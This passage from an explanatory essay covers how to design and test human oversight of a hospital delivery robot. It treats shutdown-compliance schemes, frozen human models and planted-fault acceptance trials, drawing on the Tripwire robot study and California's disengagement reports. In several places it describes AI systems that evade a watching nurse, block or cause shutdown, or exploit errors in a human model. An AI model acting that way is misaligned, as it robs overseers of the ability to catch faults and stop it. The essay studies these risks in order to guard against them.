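Path-specific objectives also don't prevent side effects. A robot might travel at night because it can move faster through clear corridors, and the nurse would then miss its faults even though it wasn't trying to avoid her. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of an article recommender, the method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw.

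The scores are also hard to estimate. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't separate an action's effects through the nurse from its other effects, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about how the nurse behaves.

### Holding the human model fixed

A simpler version trains the human model separately and stops updating it while the robot learns its policy. Farquhar and colleagues treat a frozen model of a person's preferences as a special case of their method. With a frozen predictor of halts, the robot could still infer from the nurse's past halts that she dislikes the approach to the stairs.

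Even if the model is frozen, the robot could lower the predicted chance of a halt by changing how closely the nurse is watching, if that is one of the model's inputs. The designer should fix this input at a normal level whenever the robot compares plans, and train the model on runs where somebody was watching properly.

The model will also go out of date as staff get used to the robot. Updating it regularly helps, but gives a robot that plans far enough ahead a reason to influence the data for the next update. Between updates, the robot may find plans that score well only because the model is wrong, much as the agent in Road Runner found a place to die that the Blocker had missed. People should therefore choose the data and approve each update.

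### Neither blocking nor causing a shutdown

Researchers have recently looked for ways to put obedience ahead of the task. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (December 2025) set three requirements. A system should never block a shutdown when told to shut down, and should never cause one without being told to. Its preferences about the task and its preferences about shutdown should also be independent of each other.

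They prove that the third requirement makes the total value the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. The first two requirements can then always hold only if the shutdown part depends on what the person has ordered. For instance, the system could get a bonus for being off when told to stop and for being on otherwise.

Learning this from people's choices is unreliable. If the training data leave out what the person had ordered, the system learns whichever preference is more common and tends to either block shutdowns or cause them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building in the bonus.

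But no fixed bonus is large enough for every task. With a bonus of 50 for obeying an order, a robot would do better to ignore the order if that let it finish six more deliveries worth 10 each. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the robot couldn't choose between routes. Their solution is a *lexicographic* ordering, which works like alphabetical order. The system first compares plans by whether they comply with the order, and considers the task only to break ties.

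This handles disobedience better than evasion. The model takes the person's order as given, so a system could meet all three requirements and still influence whether she gives it. When the model allows for human error, it also assumes that people make mistakes about the task but not about shutdown, whereas the nurse's mistake on route A is about when to stop the robot.

Another approach aims to make agents indifferent to how long they run. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while doing as well as possible within each. The agents came close to both goals in small gridworlds. An agent with no preference for a longer run has less reason to resist shutdown, but longer runs are often more useful. In an example from *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent can collect more coins by extending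 a game from two steps to five, but the trained agent still chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers.

Bengio and colleagues recommend that shutdown and override mechanisms operate outside an agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. This makes it harder for the agent to disable them, but it doesn't ensure that a human overseer notices when to use them.

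Carey and Everitt propose making obedience, vigilance and caution conditions that every policy must meet before the system compares policies by reward. A hospital could approximate the vigilance condition with a minimum detection rate, which people, not the robot, would measure in trials. This limit also covers side effects. If the nurse watches fewer trips because the robot has been reliable for months, her detection rate may fall below the minimum even though the robot has not evaded her. The hospital would then have to get someone to watch more closely or add another check.

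## Testing whether the design works

Everyday records can't show whether a design meets a minimum detection rate, because they include the times nurses pressed the stop button but not the faults the nurses missed. The designer therefore needs an *acceptance test*, a trial that a new design must pass before it replaces the old one.

### The acceptance test

The hospital randomly assigns nurses to the old or the new design. Each nurse supervises some fault-free runs and some with a planted fault, without knowing which is which. Because the testers know which runs have faults, they don't have to simulate what an interrupted robot would have done. On route A, an engineer could fit worn brake pads or load another ward's medicines. A second engineer watches from out of sight with a remote brake and stops the robot before it reaches the stairs. If the nurse hasn't pressed her button by then, the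 run counts as a missed fault.

Some of the planted faults should be ones the robot's diagnostics can't detect, since the nurse is there largely to catch those. If every fault triggered a warning on the screen, the trial would only show whether nurses read the screen.

| Measure | Which runs | The new design passes if |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Sound | It is clearly lower than with the old design |
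| Detection rate | Faulty | The trial rules out a drop of more than 0.05 |
| Task outcome | All | The average value of a run is no lower |
| Time to stop | Faulty | The robot stops in time at least as often |

The task outcome belongs on the list because a justified halt can still do damage. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A trial usually contains more faults than ordinary work, so the designer has to average the results of sound and faulty runs separately, then weight the two averages by the real fault rate.

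Time to stop runs from the moment a fault becomes noticeable until the robot is stationary, so it includes both the nurse's reaction and the braking. Its average can mislead because it leaves out the faults she never caught. If a new design made her miss all the faults she used to catch slowly, her average would improve. The share of faulty runs that end in a timely stop doesn't have this problem.

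### Why the interruption rate misleads

Suppose the hospital tests two new designs on route A, where 10% of runs are faulty. Both show the robot's next turn on a screen, which cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.1. Design two also has a padded casing that muffles the sound of grinding brakes. As before, a finished sound run is worth 10, a faulty run that nobody stops −20 and a halted run −4. (The time spent showing the message is left out.)

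| | Old design | Design one | Design two |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Detection rate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share of runs that nurses interrupt | 45% | 18% | 12% |
| Average value of a run | 3.4 | 7.18 | 6.22 |

Design two has the fewest interruptions, but it is worth less than design one. It is also worth less than route A with no stop button, which would be worth 7, because the nurse now catches too few faults to make up for her false alarms.

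Average value isn't a sufficient test either. Design two easily beats the old design on it, but the old design would be better if an unstopped fault were valued below about −67. Nobody can value a rare accident that precisely, so the detection rate needs its own pass mark.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this kind of supervision. The theory separates how well a person can tell faulty runs from sound ones from how readily she presses the button. The usual measure of the former is

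d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For the old design, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. It rises to 2.6 with design one and falls to 0.8 with design two. A nurse who merely became more reluctant to press the button might go from rates of 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1. Her d′ would still be 1.5, so she would be no better at recognising faults, although she would interrupt only 15% of runs.

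A study that reports only fewer interruptions therefore doesn't show whether people still catch faults. If the rate on route A fell from 45% to 18%, the nurse might have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a detection rate of 0.9, or she might have a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and catch no faults, since both combinations give 18%. When every run in a study is sound, as in the table-clearing experiment, fewer interruptions do mean fewer false alarms, but no later analysis can show what people would have done about a fault.

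### How many runs to test

The standard approximation for comparing two rates is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / D²

where n is the number of runs for each design, p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates, and D is the difference that matters. The value of z₁ depends on how often the designer will accept a false positive result. The value of z₂ depends on the trial's *power*, which is its chance of succeeding if the new design is as good as hoped. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

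For false alarms, the expected rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so D is 0.3. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.33 / 0.09, or about 29 sound runs per design.

The designer wants to show that the detection rate has not dropped from 0.9 by more than 0.05. This is a *non-inferiority* test, which is one-sided because an improvement would be welcome, so z₁ is 1.645. Both expected rates are 0.9 and D is 0.05, which gives 6.183 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 446 faulty runs per design.

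Showing that a design is safe takes about 15 times as many runs as showing that it is less annoying. Small trials often find "no significant difference" in detection, which is weak evidence that the design is safe. If nurses caught 18 of 20 planted faults with each design, the result would still be compatible with a true drop of about 16 percentage points.

The chosen margin of 0.05 is fairly generous, since it would allow the share of missed faults to rise from 10% to 15%. A margin of 0.02 would require about 2,800 faulty runs per design. Even with the 0.05 margin, a design that leaves detection unchanged has a one-in-five chance of failing the test.

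The formula is also accurate only if runs are independent, but results from the same nurse tend to be similar. If each nurse supervises ten faulty runs and the correlation between her results is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many faulty runs, or about 850 runs and 85 nurses per design.

Making half the runs faulty would shorten the trial, but nurses who see a fault every few minutes will watch more closely than they would on the ward. Before allowing for the correlation, each design needs about 4,460 runs if 10% are faulty and 44,600 if 1% are. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the trial with frequent faults and a smaller part at a realistic rate, to see how far detection falls.

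### Measuring safety and task success together

*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, November 2026) shows why a trial should report safety and task success together. The study tested kitchen robots in 168 simulated scenes where a person got in the way, moved objects or worked nearby. An AI agent directed the robot by starting a ready-made control policy, but the agent couldn't react while the policy was running. In the new system, TRIP, the agent also writes a small program, or tripwire, that monitors the person and halts the robot when something needs attention. Software triggers these halts instead of a human supervisor, but measuring them poses the same problem.

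Any contact with the person counted as a failure, even if the robot finished its task. These are the results for the strongest of the four control policies:

| | Task done without contact | Contact | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35 | 86 | 47 |
| Agent without tripwires | 52 | 66 | 50 |
| Agent with tripwires | 65 | 32 | 71 |

With tripwires, there were half as many contacts (34 fewer) but only 13 more successes, so many of the avoided contacts seem to have become unfinished tasks. In most of the unfinished scenes, the agent gave up. When nobody was in the kitchen, tripwires barely changed the success rate (73.2% with them, 73.8% without).

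The researchers also tried a simple rule that held the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 metres. The robot avoided contact in 86.0% of the scenes used to measure safety, compared with 81.3% with TRIP, so the rule would have looked better in a trial that measured only contact. But the robot finished only 16.1% of its tasks, fewer than it did with the policy alone.

The researchers measured safety only on the 150 scenes that at least one method could complete with nobody present. Otherwise, a robot could have looked safe because it never got far enough to meet anyone. A hospital trial needs a similar precaution, because a robot that stays in the pharmacy would have no false alarms.

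The simulator paused while the software computed, so its results don't include the delay before a stop. On a real robot arm, a tripwire check took 0.24 seconds on average, while a decision by the agent took 4.3 seconds. When a person blocked the arm or moved its target, TRIP succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for the agent without tripwires and 1 for the policy alone. In every trial the person was one of the researchers, who presumably knew what the arm was likely to do.

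### Whom to test, and for how long

The people in the trial should resemble those who will supervise the robot, including new and experienced staff, tested both when attentive and when busy with something else. The results for each group matter as well as the average. If the four groups are the same size and detection is 0.95 in three of them but 0.75 among busy, experienced nurses, the average is 0.90 and the design appears to pass. Testing each group to the same standard would take 446 faulty runs per group. If the hospital can't do that many runs, it should concentrate on busy, experienced staff, who are the most likely to miss a fault.

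Tests with new staff reveal more about false alarms. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes earlier research in which drivers who lacked trust in self-driving cars took over from them more quickly. If designers test only with people who already trust the robot, they may therefore conclude that it doesn't need to explain itself.

Attention can fade even within one session, as it did in Anthropic's test with planted commands, but a single session is too short to show what happens once supervising becomes routine. The hospital should plant faults in the first week, after a month and after six months, and compare the detection rates. It should tell staff in advance that some faults will be planted and that they should treat every fault as real. This warning may keep them alert. If it does, the hospital has to keep planting faults after the trial, or the measured detection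 rate will no longer apply.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public count of interruptions comes from California, which for about a decade required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. The figures were not a sound basis for ranking companies by miles per disengagement.

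Many disengagements weren't human interruptions. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, an early report by Google listed 341 disengagements, of which 272 were failures of the technology and 69 were takeovers the driver started for safety reasons. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* notes that researchers also found a category of planned disengagements, which companies caused by injecting faults. A company could therefore look worse for testing its cars this way.

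*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that the drivers sometimes took over because they were uncomfortable or did not trust the system. The reports gave no way to distinguish these takeovers from ones that prevented a crash, and they did not record faults that drivers missed. The drivers also needed special training and a good driving record, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how ordinary owners would supervise a car.

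Companies could also change the number of disengagements without changing the car's ability. Google said that its aim was "not to minimize disengages" but to gather data safely, and Automotive Fleet reported that Google set its thresholds conservatively for this reason. Test mileage also fell from over 9 million miles to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Dividing disengagements by miles corrects for this change, but not for differences between quiet roads and city streets. Lin, Guo and colleagues conclude in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that such data are useful for monitoring, but can't rank systems unless the events, the amount and conditions of driving, and the way companies record events are comparable.

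California has since dropped its disengagement count. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies now report each month how far their test cars drove, how often the cars braked hard and how often a test driver took over because of a system failure. They must report these failures even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened.

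Companies also have to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, for how many minutes, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles. These reports directly measure the harm a stop can do. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) mentions that in 2023 activists immobilised cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

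The new figures describe faults and harmful stops better than the old count did, but they can't replace an acceptance test. They no longer include cases where a driver takes over from a car that is working properly, so they can't give a false-alarm rate. They include a fault that the driver misses only if it leads to another reportable event, such as a crash or hard braking, so they can't give a detection rate either.

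### Changes after release

A test result applies only to the conditions and the version that the hospital tested. In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after robotaxis drove through construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Days later, Waymo recalled robotaxis because they had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo's years of driving had not ruled out a serious fault in a particular setting. A hospital that moves its robot to a building with different corridors should therefore plant faults there before relying on the old results.

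Software updates need testing too, even when the task results stay the same. In a random sample of 40 scenes from the *Tripwire* study, using a different AI model as TRIP's agent meant that successes fell only from 15 to 13, but contacts rose from 9 to 17. The hospital could repeat the small test of sound runs after every update, and the full test with planted faults after any change to how the robot moves or to what nurses see, hear or control.

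Testers should compare each new version with the original design as well as the previous version. If five updates in a row each lowered the detection rate by 0.05, every update would be within the margin, but the rate would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.65.
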